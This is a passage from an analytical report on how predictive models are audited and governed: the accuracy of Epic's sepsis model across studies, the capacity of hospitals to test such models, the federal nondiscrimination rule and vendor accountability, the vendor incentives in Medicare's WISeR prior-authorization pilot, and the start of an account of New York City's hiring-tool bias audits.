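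Version 1 added to the problem by using antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor sees a feverish patient at 10:00, suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics. The order enters the record, and at 10:15 the patient's score rises above 6. At 14:00 a blood test shows organ damage, so the patient meets a standard definition of sepsis. An evaluator who measures from the 14:00 onset would credit the model with almost four hours of warning, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the alert appeared. Antibiotic orders are useful information, since patients being treated for an infection are at higher risk, but they make a model look better at early warning than it is.

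In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues used records from 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan to test how much version 1 depended on what clinicians had already done. The AUROC was 0.62 for scores from before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, reports that the AUROC fell to 53% for scores from before the first blood culture order. According to Dutta and colleagues, it was 0.47 for scores from before treatment began. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) says the model was no more accurate than a coin toss before any treatment or test. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist on the team, suspected that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has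 sepsis".

Some loss of accuracy is expected in this kind of test, because a patient's record contains less information early on. But version 2 later lost little accuracy in similar tests, so a sepsis model can work without depending on a doctor's suspicion of sepsis.

### Version 1 at other hospitals

A later study examined why the Epic sepsis model's performance varied, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. It covered more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals between January 2020 and June 2022. The model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 and was lowest at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of encounters.

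Patel and colleagues combined these nine hospitals with the two Michigan studies, totaling 922,754 patients. The pooled AUROC was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70), and none of the 11 results reached the bottom of Epic's range. The average is not much help to an individual hospital, because almost all the variation came from real differences between sites. The evidence is also fairly narrow, since nine of the results come from one study and the other two from one health system. The pooled analysis does not include a 2023 validation study by Cull and colleagues, which found an AUROC of 0.83 using diagnosis codes to define sepsis.

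Epic overstated the accuracy of some products more than others. Patel and colleagues found that Epic's deterioration index had a pooled AUROC of 0.79 in outside tests, almost the same as the 0.80 from Epic's own sites. For the end-of-life index, the outside figure was 0.76 and Epic's was 0.89.

Ostermayer and colleagues tested version 1 on 145,885 emergency department encounters in Houston in 2023. Half the alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero. Using a six-hour window, they calculated a sensitivity of 14.7% and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 7.6%. The sensitivity is somewhat high because the calculation treats 1,703 patients who had both sepsis and an alert, but more than six hours apart, as though they did not have sepsis. Counting them as missed cases would reduce the sensitivity to about 10%.

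| Test of version 1 | Encounters | How researchers identified sepsis | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's own | 405,000 | Diagnosis plus a clinician's action | 0.76 to 0.83 | Not listed | 16% |
| Bennett and colleagues | 8,206 | Diagnosis codes | 0.73 | 66% | 44% |
| Michigan audit, 2021 | 38,455 | CDC and Medicare criteria | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Ostermayer and colleagues | 145,885 | Organ damage, blood culture and antibiotics | Not reported | 14.7% | 7.6% |

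Bennett's PPV is so much higher partly because 18% of the stays in that study had a sepsis code, compared with about 7% in the Michigan audit.

### What changed in version 2

Epic released version 2 in November 2022, with changes that closely matched the critics' complaints. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports, based on company documents, that Epic reduced the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and adopted a more widely accepted definition of onset. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it.

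The first large outside study of version 2 appeared in February 2026, more than three years after the release. Wong and colleagues analyzed 227,091 encounters at four health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare and MetroHealth. Version 2's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. At the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases in each system, its PPV ranged from 0.13 to 0.26. Version 1, which ran silently on the same patients, had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and PPVs from 0.07 to 0.14. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold.

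This comparison favored version 2 in two ways. Epic trained version 2 to predict Sepsis-3, the definition of sepsis the researchers used, but trained version 1 on a different definition. Each health system also fine-tuned version 2 on its own records. These are advantages for a hospital that can do the same, but it is unclear from the results how much of the gain came from a better model and how much from local training.

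Version 2 was also generating live alerts during the study. Alerts can prompt the orders that researchers use to identify sepsis, which inflates the model's measured accuracy. Wong and colleagues compared sepsis rates before and after the switch to check for this and found no significant change. Tests that hid the scores from clinicians are better evidence, and their results were similar. Dutta and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.89 at Mass General Brigham, and Tuttle and colleagues 0.86 at three other Massachusetts hospitals, which used the model without local training.

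Version 2 also appears to rely much less on doctors already suspecting sepsis. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the patients the model correctly flagged, the median warning time before a clinician acted ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours at Michigan. Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUROC when they used only scores from before the first order for cultures or antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. Some dependence on clinicians' decisions may therefore remain.

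False alarms are still common. Wong and colleagues estimate that, for a 12-hour warning period, staff would have to handle or mute between 21 and 35 alerts to catch one case. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, performance worsened, with the AUROC per prediction falling from 0.62 to 0.53. Dutta and colleagues found that no threshold produced a PPV above 50%.

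Many hospitals still use version 1. In May 2025, 125 organizations used it and 78 used version 2, according to figures Epic gave to Dutta and colleagues. By August, 95 had version 2, but more than 100 remained on version 1. Retraining takes staff and data that some hospitals may lack. But even without retraining, the version 2 that Tuttle and colleagues tested had a higher AUROC than version 1 had in most outside tests, so the effort of retraining is not a strong reason to keep version 1.

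### Rebuilding Michigan's results

Michigan's PPV of 0.13 follows from three other numbers that Wong and colleagues report for that site. Sepsis occurred in 4.1% of the encounters in the analysis, sensitivity was 0.60 and specificity was 0.83. Out of 10,000 such encounters, 410 would involve sepsis, and the model would flag 60% of them, or 246. The other 9,590 patients would not have sepsis, but the model would flag 17% of them anyway, or about 1,630. So:

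PPV = 246 / (246 + 1,630) = 0.13

A hospital that acted on every flag would therefore assess about eight patients to find one case, as in the 2021 audit, but version 2 caught 60% of cases at that PPV, up from a third for version 1. Version 2 also performed better at MetroHealth than these figures suggest, with a specificity of 0.96. Its PPV there was 20% because only 1.8% of encounters involved sepsis. At Michigan's rate of sepsis, the same specificity would have produced a PPV of about 39%.

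The sensitivity of 0.60 leaves out some patients. Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour without a blood count, because version 2 cannot score them reliably. At Michigan this removed 30.1% of all sepsis cases. Out of every 1,000 patients with sepsis, 301 had no usable score in time, and the model flagged 60% of the other 699, or about 419. If the excluded patients count as missed, the sensitivity is:

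419 / 1,000 = 0.42

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of sepsis after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| PPV | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sensitivity if excluded cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

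Whether to count these patients as missed depends on what the hospital wants to know. Patients who have sepsis within an hour of arrival are often visibly ill, and an alert would have given staff very little extra time. Excluding them is reasonable when judging how well the model ranks the people it can score. But a hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis patients the tool will flag in advance should use the lower figure, because staff who expect the model to find 60% of cases may be less watchful than they should be.

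### The MetroHealth trial

The best evidence that alerts can help despite a predictor's low accuracy comes from a trial of version 1 at MetroHealth between August and December 2019. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, divided emergency patients into two groups by the last digit of their internal ID numbers. When the score of a patient in the first group crossed the threshold, a flag appeared in the electronic record and the department's pharmacist received a notification. For the second group, the software recorded the alert without showing it to anyone.

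The study included 598 patients. Those in the alert group received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. They also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of the hospital, compared with 22.5 for the others. Sepsis alerts can lead to unnecessary treatment, but doctors did not give antibiotics to a larger share of patients in the alert group.

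Fewer patients in the alert group died, but the difference could be due to chance. Tarabichi's lecture gives 28-day death rates of 6.0% with alerts and 9.9% without (p = 0.077). If those were the true rates, a trial would need roughly 750 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and this one had about 300 per group. It also ended early because the new workflow seemed effective, according to Epic's director of nursing informatics, Emily Barey. Trials that stop when the results look good tend to exaggerate the benefit.

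The trial tested the model together with a pharmacy response. Pharmacists could prepare drugs as soon as the notification arrived, and the median time between a doctor's order and the first dose fell from 0.7 hours to 0.4. A simpler trigger might have achieved much of this. Before the trial, the hospital had also tested the model silently for nine months, restricted it to the emergency department and worked out the response with doctors, nurses and pharmacists. Hospitals that only switch on the alert may not get the same benefit. The Hospitalist (2022) reports a study of just over 200 patients at another hospital, where the model made little difference to how soon septic patients got antibiotics.

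It is also uncertain how the faster treatment helped. Patients in the trial who got antibiotics sooner tended to spend more days alive and out of the hospital, but the correlation was weak (-0.18), so time to antibiotics accounts for only about 3% of the variation in that outcome. Some of the benefit may have come from other care that the flag prompted, or from chance.

Trials of other models also suggest that alerts speed up treatment, though sometimes only slightly. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a cluster-randomized trial at a Thai hospital. With a machine-learning alert, the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes, perhaps because the hospital was already quick.

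Claims that Epic's model greatly reduces deaths rest on weaker evidence. Barey cited customers' reports of a 20.6% fall in sepsis mortality. Cull and colleagues compared a hospital's results before and after it introduced alerts, and found 44% lower odds of in-hospital death from sepsis afterward. Dutta and colleagues point out that this study used billing codes to identify sepsis patients, and that greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to diagnose milder cases. For example, a hospital might record 100 sepsis cases and 20 deaths in one year. The next year it might have the same numbers but also label 50 mild cases as sepsis, with one death among them. The death rate would fall from 20% to 14%, although the alerts had saved nobody.

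### The Bayesian Health mortality study

A much larger prospective study of Bayesian Health's Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Among the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics, those whose doctors responded promptly to the alert were 18% less likely to die in the hospital, according to Medical Device Network. The system detected 82% of sepsis cases.

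The study did not randomize patients, and everyone it compared had received an alert. It shows that patients whose doctors responded quickly did better than patients whose doctors did not, but not that patients did better with the system than without it. The difference in deaths could have other causes. Overcrowding might both slow doctors' responses and worsen care. Doctors might also hesitate over patients with several serious illnesses, whose symptoms are harder to interpret and who are more likely to die anyway. Statistical adjustment can reduce these problems only for factors the researchers measured.

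The results are still encouraging, because alerts would be expected to save lives by prompting a quick response. Researchers could separate the effect of the system from the effect of attentive staff by hiding the alerts for a randomly chosen group, as MetroHealth did. Medical Device Network credits this study for the FDA's clearance of the product, but the FDA's summary presents the separate accuracy test instead.

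### What accuracy audits cannot show about harm

Version 1 missed about 1,700 of the roughly 2,540 sepsis cases in the Michigan audit, but none of these audits counted how many patients received treatment later than they would have without the software.

The audits also miss some of the most serious failures. Wong and colleagues note that their definition of sepsis requires cultures and antibiotics, so it leaves out septic patients who never received treatment. If the model failed to flag such a patient, the audit would record a correct negative, and if staff ignored a correct warning, it would record a false alarm.

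Even an accurate prediction may come too late to be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* surveyed 153 clinicians at three medical centers, using descriptions of eight real sepsis cases. On average, the clinicians recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At Mass General Brigham, version 2's median warning came 3.4 hours before that point, which would count as early in an audit but late to these clinicians. The survey may exaggerate the gap, since clinicians reading a short case description in a study about sepsis are probably quicker to suspect it than busy doctors on a ward.

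The MetroHealth trial and the Bayesian Health mortality analysis looked at patients whom the models had flagged, so neither could detect harm to patients the models had missed. For example, a low score might reassure a nurse who would otherwise have called a doctor. To detect such harm, researchers would have to compare how quickly unflagged patients with sepsis received treatment with and without the system. The organizations still using version 1 could study part of this when they upgrade. If they switched their hospitals to version 2 in a random order, they could compare treatment times and deaths among all their sepsis patients, including those whom neither version flagged.

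## Whether hospitals can check the tools they buy

Most of the sepsis audits came from large health systems with research staff. If buyers are to provide the oversight that federal rules do not, ordinary hospitals have to do similar audits of every tool they buy and repeat them when a tool changes. Large systems can do this, though many audit only some of their models. Small hospitals usually cannot, partly because they have few analysts and partly because they treat too few patients with sepsis to measure a model's accuracy.

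### How a hospital tests a model

Local validation starts with outcome labels, a record of which patients developed sepsis and when. Software can quickly apply a standard definition of sepsis to thousands of stays. Physicians reading the charts take much longer, but they can also find some of the septic patients whom nobody treated. The hospital should choose its definition before it sees the model's scores, or it may be tempted to pick whichever one gives the result it wants.

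The next stage is a silent trial, in which the model scores current patients but staff do not see the scores. Testing on old records isn't enough, because they can contain information that the model would not have had in time. If a nurse measures a patient's blood pressure at 10:00 and enters it at 11:30, the finished record shows a reading at 10:00, so a test on old data gives the model that reading 90 minutes too early. Because staff do not see alerts during a silent trial, the alerts also can't influence the patient outcomes used to evaluate the model.

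The hospital can then set an alert threshold. For each candidate score, analysts count the cases caught, the alerts per day and the warning time before treatment. The staff who will respond decide how many alerts they can handle. It is safer to choose the threshold on the first few months of data and check it on the rest, because a threshold picked to suit one group of patients tends to do worse on the next.

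Subgroup checks compare sensitivity and false alarms by race, sex, age or language. A gap may come from the model or from differences in the care patients received. If doctors order fewer blood tests for one group, the model has less information about those patients. Zhang, Mattie and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing the “elephant in the room” of AI clinical decision support*, point out that race and ethnicity may be missing from the data, and that a clinician reviewing a single recommendation cannot correct for bias.

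Once the model is live, weekly counts of alerts and missing inputs will catch sudden faults, such as a laboratory renaming a test so that the model stops receiving the result. To find a slow decline, the hospital has to repeat the comparison with outcome labels. When the vendor releases an update, the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same patients with one version's output hidden, as Wong and colleagues did with the two versions of Epic's model.

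### The patients and staff it takes

Suppose that a model catches 60% of sepsis cases. To measure this to within five percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, a hospital needs:

1.96² × 0.60 × 0.40 / 0.05² ≈ 369 sepsis cases

If 3% of stays involve sepsis, a hospital needs about 12,300 stays to collect 369 sepsis cases, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 60% to within about 5 percentage points at 95% confidence. A health system with 100,000 stays a year would have that many in a little over six weeks, but a hospital with 2,000 stays a year would need about six years. After one year the small hospital would have 60 cases, and if it measured a sensitivity of 60%, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 72%. Checking a group that makes up a tenth of the cases with the same precision would take ten times as long, which is more than a year for the large system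 and about 60 years for the small hospital.

Published audits usually give the number of patients but not the hours of work. The estimate below is based on MetroHealth's nine-month silent trial and assumes a modest chart review. It could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Extract scores and outcomes | One analyst for four weeks | 160 |
| Label outcomes | Two physicians each read 300 charts, at 15 minutes a chart | 150 |
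| Run the silent trial | Four analyst hours a week for 39 weeks | 156 |
| Choose a threshold and a response | Six staff at ten one-hour meetings | 60 |
| Check subgroups and write up the results | One analyst for a week | 40 |
| Total | | 566 |

That is about a third of one person's working year for one model, and four hours a week of monitoring would add about 200 hours a year. Most hospitals run several models. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that hospitals with at least one predictive use had an average of five of the seven uses on its list. Testing five models this way would take about 2,800 hours, or a year and a half of one person's time. The total would probably be lower, because a hospital can reuse its data extraction work, and a tool that predicts missed appointments needs less scrutiny than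 a sepsis alert.

A hospital system that runs the same model at ten hospitals can spread the work of checking it across all of them. Zhang and colleagues list requirements that extra staff time cannot meet, including reliable digital infrastructure and a vendor that responds quickly to safety problems. They expect mainly well-resourced academic networks to have the necessary data systems and expertise, and warn that smaller providers serving disadvantaged patients may be left behind.

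### How many hospitals test their models

The best evidence comes from a federally funded survey that the American Hospital Association runs each year. Nong and colleagues analyzed the 2023 responses in *Health Affairs* in 2025. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, they found that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, testing was more common at hospitals with higher margins and at those that built their own models rather than using their record vendor's.

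Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found some improvement a year later. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their record systems. Of those hospitals, 71% had tested all or most of their models for accuracy on local data, up from 63%, and 57% had tested all or most for bias, up from 44%, though there were large differences between hospitals.

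| Hospitals, 2024 | Use predictive AI | Tested all or most models for accuracy | Tested all or most for bias | Monitor all or most after launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Members of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access (very small, usually remote) | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Use the market-leading record system (Epic) | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
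| Use another record system | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

Independent hospitals are much less likely than system members to use predictive models, and those that do are much less likely to test them. Multiplying the two columns shows that about 22% of independent hospitals and about 21% of system members use predictive models without having tested most of them for accuracy. Since roughly 70% of hospitals belong to a system, most hospitals running largely untested models are in systems, which are the buyers best placed to test them, so a shortage of staff at small hospitals only partly explains the lack of testing.

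The survey may overstate how much testing happens. One person, usually the chief information officer, answers for each hospital, and about half of hospitals responded in 2024. Hospitals could also count tests on data from the whole health system, so one central test could count for every member hospital, even one with quite different patients. Another 15% of users did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, which leaves only about 3% who reported testing none. Not knowing seems to be a bigger problem than deciding not to test, even though 97% of users named someone accountable for evaluation.

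The survey did not ask how hospitals tested their models or whether they acted on the results. Many hospitals kept using version 1 of Epic's sepsis model for years after the Michigan audit, so poor results do not always lead a hospital to stop using a model.

Richwine and colleagues found in the 2025 survey that 69% of hospitals used predictive AI. In that survey, 57% had it inside their record systems, compared with Chang's 71% a year earlier, but this may not be a real decline because the survey's wording had changed and the two teams treated "don't know" answers differently. Richwine's team did not report on testing, so the newest national figures on that come from mid-2024, before vendors had to supply model cards.

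### What a contract can require

Hospitals can still ask for the information on those cards, and a vendor may agree to provide it. But a hospital that wants to test a model itself needs other terms too:

- a log of every score, with its time and inputs, since no test is possible without one;
- a silent period before the hospital commits to paying;
- notice of each update, and permission to keep the old version until the hospital has tested the new one;
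- freedom to publish the results and share them with other customers;
- a way out of the contract if the model misses an agreed standard.

Hospitals and vendors usually keep their contracts confidential, so there is little public evidence about which of these terms vendors refuse. In 2009, Ross Koppel and David Kreda reported in the medical journal JAMA that vendors of record systems had used "hold harmless" clauses to shift liability to hospitals and clinicians, even when users had followed the vendor's instructions. The vendors reasoned that trained clinicians should catch the software's mistakes. Contracts may have changed since, but this reasoning closely resembles the argument for exempting decision support software from device law.

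Vendors can reasonably object to guaranteeing accuracy, because a model's sensitivity depends on things they don't control: the hospital's definition of sepsis, its threshold and how promptly nurses enter data. A fairer contract term would set the definition, threshold and test period in advance and let the hospital cancel if the model falls short. Vendors have much less reason to refuse to provide a log of scores or notice of updates, because they control both.

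A hospital's bargaining power matters more than how its contract is drafted. A hospital is unlikely to replace its record system over a sepsis model. It could buy a competing model, but that model would need data from the record system. Richwine and colleagues found that, among hospitals using predictive AI, those using Epic's record system were 39 percentage points more likely to get models from their record vendor, after adjusting for size, ownership and other traits. A large hospital system can threaten to buy elsewhere or build its own model, but an independent hospital rarely can.

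### The federal nondiscrimination rule

One federal rule does require hospitals to look at the tools they use. HHS issued it in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, including nearly every hospital. The rule covers "patient care decision support tools", meaning any tool, automated or not, that a provider uses to support clinical decisions. That includes a paper checklist, as well as a sepsis predictor, whether or not the FDA considers the predictor a device.

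Since May 1, 2025, providers have had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model uses age, so the duty covers it. A hospital that uses the model does not have to remove age, which is a legitimate medical predictor, but it should have some basis for believing that the model is fair to both older and younger patients.

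HHS decides case by case what is reasonable. It has said it may consider the provider's size and resources, whether the provider used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer disclosed about possible discrimination, and whether the provider has a process for evaluating tools. A 900-bed teaching hospital would therefore have to do more than a rural clinic. This is fair to the clinic, but it gives the clinic's patients less protection. The end of the model card requirement may also weaken the rule, since a hospital that receives less information from vendors has less reason to suspect a problem.

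The nondiscrimination rule's duty on decision tools appears to have survived into late 2026. A federal court struck down the rule's protections for gender identity in October 2025 but did not end this duty. ONC relied on the rule when it repealed the model cards in October 2026, and Nonalgorithmic still treated the rule as in force on November 3.

The rule has limits even when hospitals comply. The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, so it does not cover a model that uses only lab results, even if the model works worse for one racial group. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but someone would first have to notice the difference. The rule applies to the hospital but not the vendor, unless the vendor receives federal health funds.

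### Who should be responsible

Hospitals and doctors' groups say that the companies that build AI tools should be accountable for them. This argument became prominent in October 2026, when the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The request drew more than 500 responses, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Provider groups argued that a tool's maker is best equipped to evaluate it (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The American Telemedicine Association's lobbying arm also called for manufacturer accountability (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

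These comments concern generative AI, but hospitals had already made a similar case for AI devices in general, which include narrow models. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) argues that vendors "must be responsible for the ongoing integrity of the tools they sell". It says that hospitals do assess their models but have trouble finding flaws in a system whose workings they cannot see, and that some rural hospitals lack the staff to monitor models at all. The association wants standards that would make vendors measure performance, investigate when it drops below a set level and tell users what they find.

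Industry groups reply that performance depends on how and where people use a tool. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce represents health systems as well as developers. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) asks the FDA to judge devices under defined conditions of use and to consider how an output leads to a clinical action, including who reviews the output and how qualified they are. According to Healthcare Dive, the device makers' group AdvaMed told the FDA in response to an earlier request that existing quality rules were robust and that no single approach to monitoring would suit every device. Another trade group, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, suggested that locked models, which do not change by themselves, may not need monitoring after they go on sale.

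The point about local use is well supported. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied needed very different thresholds to catch the same share of cases, and MetroHealth's good results depended partly on its pharmacists, so no vendor could have guaranteed those outcomes from a distance. The claim about locked models is much weaker, because EuroSCORE, the heart surgery model, lost accuracy without changing.

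Local use is also no reason for the vendor to do less. If 95 small hospitals each had 60 sepsis cases a year, none could tell whether sensitivity had fallen from 60% to 55%. A vendor that collected their results would have 5,700 cases, enough to measure sensitivity to within about 1.3 percentage points. Only the hospital can choose a sensible threshold and make sure someone responds to alerts, but usually only the vendor can compare results across customers and correct the model. If either were solely responsible, it would be responsible for some failures it could not detect or fix.

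Andrea Downing, president of the patient group the Light Collective, told the FDA that patients experience a faulty device as extra visits, extra tests and confusion about why their care has changed. Most of this would not appear in a vendor's accuracy figures or a hospital's alert log.

In the same letter, the American Hospital Association also asked the FDA to confirm that monitoring standards would not apply to clinical decision support that Congress exempted from device law. It argued that hospitals often build such tools for a short-term need, and that extra requirements could delay them. That is a fair reason to exempt a tool that a hospital writes for its own wards and uses for six months, but not a product that a vendor sells to hundreds of hospitals for years. As written, the exemption would not cover sepsis alerts, but a vendor that claimed it anyway could avoid the monitoring duties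 unless the FDA objected. Its customers would include the small hospitals that the association says cannot do the monitoring themselves.

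## Vendor models in insurance, hiring and lending

A hospital can check whether the FDA has cleared a sepsis alert, but insurers, employers and lenders buy scoring software that no American agency examines before it goes on sale. The people it scores depend on rules about the decision itself, such as Medicare's coverage criteria or the ban on discrimination in credit, and on the enforcement of those rules.

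### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Traditional Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65, has rarely required doctors to get approval before a procedure, but private Medicare Advantage plans routinely do. According to KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, several large insurers have faced lawsuits and congressional investigations over proprietary algorithms that sharply increased denials of care after a hospital stay.

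On January 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) brought this kind of review to traditional Medicare in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, and runs through 2031. CMS chose six technology companies from 66 applicants and assigned one to each state.

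A doctor can send the patient's records to the state's vendor before the procedure. The vendor's software helps review the request, and a licensed clinician must approve any denial. A doctor who skips this step can still treat the patient and submit a claim, but the vendor reviews the claim before Medicare pays, so the doctor may not be paid. In both cases, Medicare's regional contractor follows the vendor's decision, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026).

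Very little is public about the software. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS in March for records, including any tests of the software's accuracy or bias. An engineer at one of the vendors told Think Global Health that the AI performs much like the text-analysis programs insurers have used for decades. He also said CMS employees make the final decisions, which conflicts with the process CMS and GAO describe.

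### What CMS told the vendors

EFF published about 1,000 pages of records in September, and Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced more than 800 more on October 27 in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. The second batch includes letters that CMS sent to four of the six vendors between January and March. Hanson quotes the letters in the Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

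| Vendor and state | CMS's letter | Complaint | Vendor's written reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon, New Jersey | February 6 | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took "full responsibility" and said it had resolved most causes |
| Innovaccer, Ohio | February 20 | Online portal still not working after an extended deadline | None in the release |
| Zyter, Arizona | February 27 | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start, and said it was meeting deadlines by February 28 |
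| Virtix Health, Washington | March 17 | Blank or incomplete letters, and denial patterns that raised questions | None in the release |

Vendors were supposed to decide within three days. Hanson reports that CMS demanded a corrective-action plan from Innovaccer and threatened to withhold its payments. EFF's account of the September records instead names Virtix as the vendor that had to submit such a plan. Both accounts could be correct if CMS demanded plans from both companies, but the letters Hanson quotes support only the demand to Innovaccer.

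EFF also found in the September records that two vendors together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that Virtix refused more than it approved. A high denial rate doesn't prove that the decisions were bad, because CMS chose these services on the grounds that doctors overuse them. Innovaccer, by contrast, told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready.

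CMS caught these failures within weeks, whereas the FDA said nothing about Epic's sepsis model for four years. But most of the failures were late letters and broken websites, which are easy to notice. If software misreads a scan report and a clinician agrees with it, the denial arrives on time and looks like any other. CMS says it audits decisions against Medicare's criteria, and the results of those audits would be much better evidence about the software than the letters are.

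### How the vendors earn money

Medicare pays its regular contractors for the cost of reviewing claims. WISeR vendors instead receive a share of the money Medicare saves when they refuse a request, and nothing for an approval. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* bases the payment for a refused request on a regional benchmark, the average Medicare spending for that service in the area, and then applies a discount, a payment rate and an adjustment for quality.

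Suppose the benchmark is $1,000, Medicare keeps the first 10% of the saving and the vendor gets 15% of the rest. (CMS's real rates may differ.) The calculation is:

$1,000 × 0.90 × 0.15 = $135

The quality adjustment depends on how accurate and timely the vendor's decisions are. EFF reports that low scores reduce payments by only 5 to 10%, so in this example the worst score would still leave the vendor with $121.50. If a vendor doubled the number of refusals that stood and had its payments reduced by the full 10%, it would earn 1.8 times as much as before (2 × 0.90).

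CMS also discourages wrong denials by paying the vendor nothing for a denial that is overturned after a doctor or patient challenges it. It pays only once per patient for each service, and doctors can resubmit as often as they like, so the vendor bears the cost of each new review. CMS can also withhold payments or end a vendor's contract. Apart from the audits, these protections work only when someone challenges a denial. If the patient gives up, the vendor earns the same whether the denial was right or wrong.

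### How often human review changes the outcome

The records EFF has described do not show how often clinicians overruled the software. The nearest figure comes from Texas, where the vendor is Cohere Health (not the language-model developer Cohere). PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, citing Washington Post Intelligence, reports that about 62% of requests there were approved on first submission and 84% after a physician's review. This means about 58% of the requests not approved at first were approved later.

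That could mean that the software was too strict and the physicians corrected it, or that the first submissions lacked documents that doctors later supplied. To tell the two apart, CMS would need each vendor to log the software's recommendation, the clinician's decision and any documents added in between. Having clinicians judge a random sample of requests without seeing the recommendation would also help, since people tend to defer to a machine's suggestion. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) notes that EFF questions whether reviewers have enough time and authority to disagree.

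Delay can hurt patients even when a procedure is eventually approved. In an April survey of 16 Washington hospitals, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved. A report from Senator Cantwell's office describes a man with severe back pain whose injection a WISeR review denied on March 4 and approved on March 30, more than seven weeks after he applied. Hanson points out that the letters to vendors do not show how many patients lost care they needed.

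In May, GAO concluded that CMS should have submitted the WISeR pilot to Congress before starting it. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a repeal. A House committee had approved a ban on funding the pilot, but that bill stalled. The temporary spending law that keeps the pilot running expires on December 11.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. It covers automated employment decision tools, regardless of model size. These are tools based on machine learning, statistics or similar methods that produce a score, classification or recommendation and substantially assist or replace an employer's judgment. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and tell candidates in the city about the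 tool at least ten business days before using it.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate / the selection rate of the group selected most often

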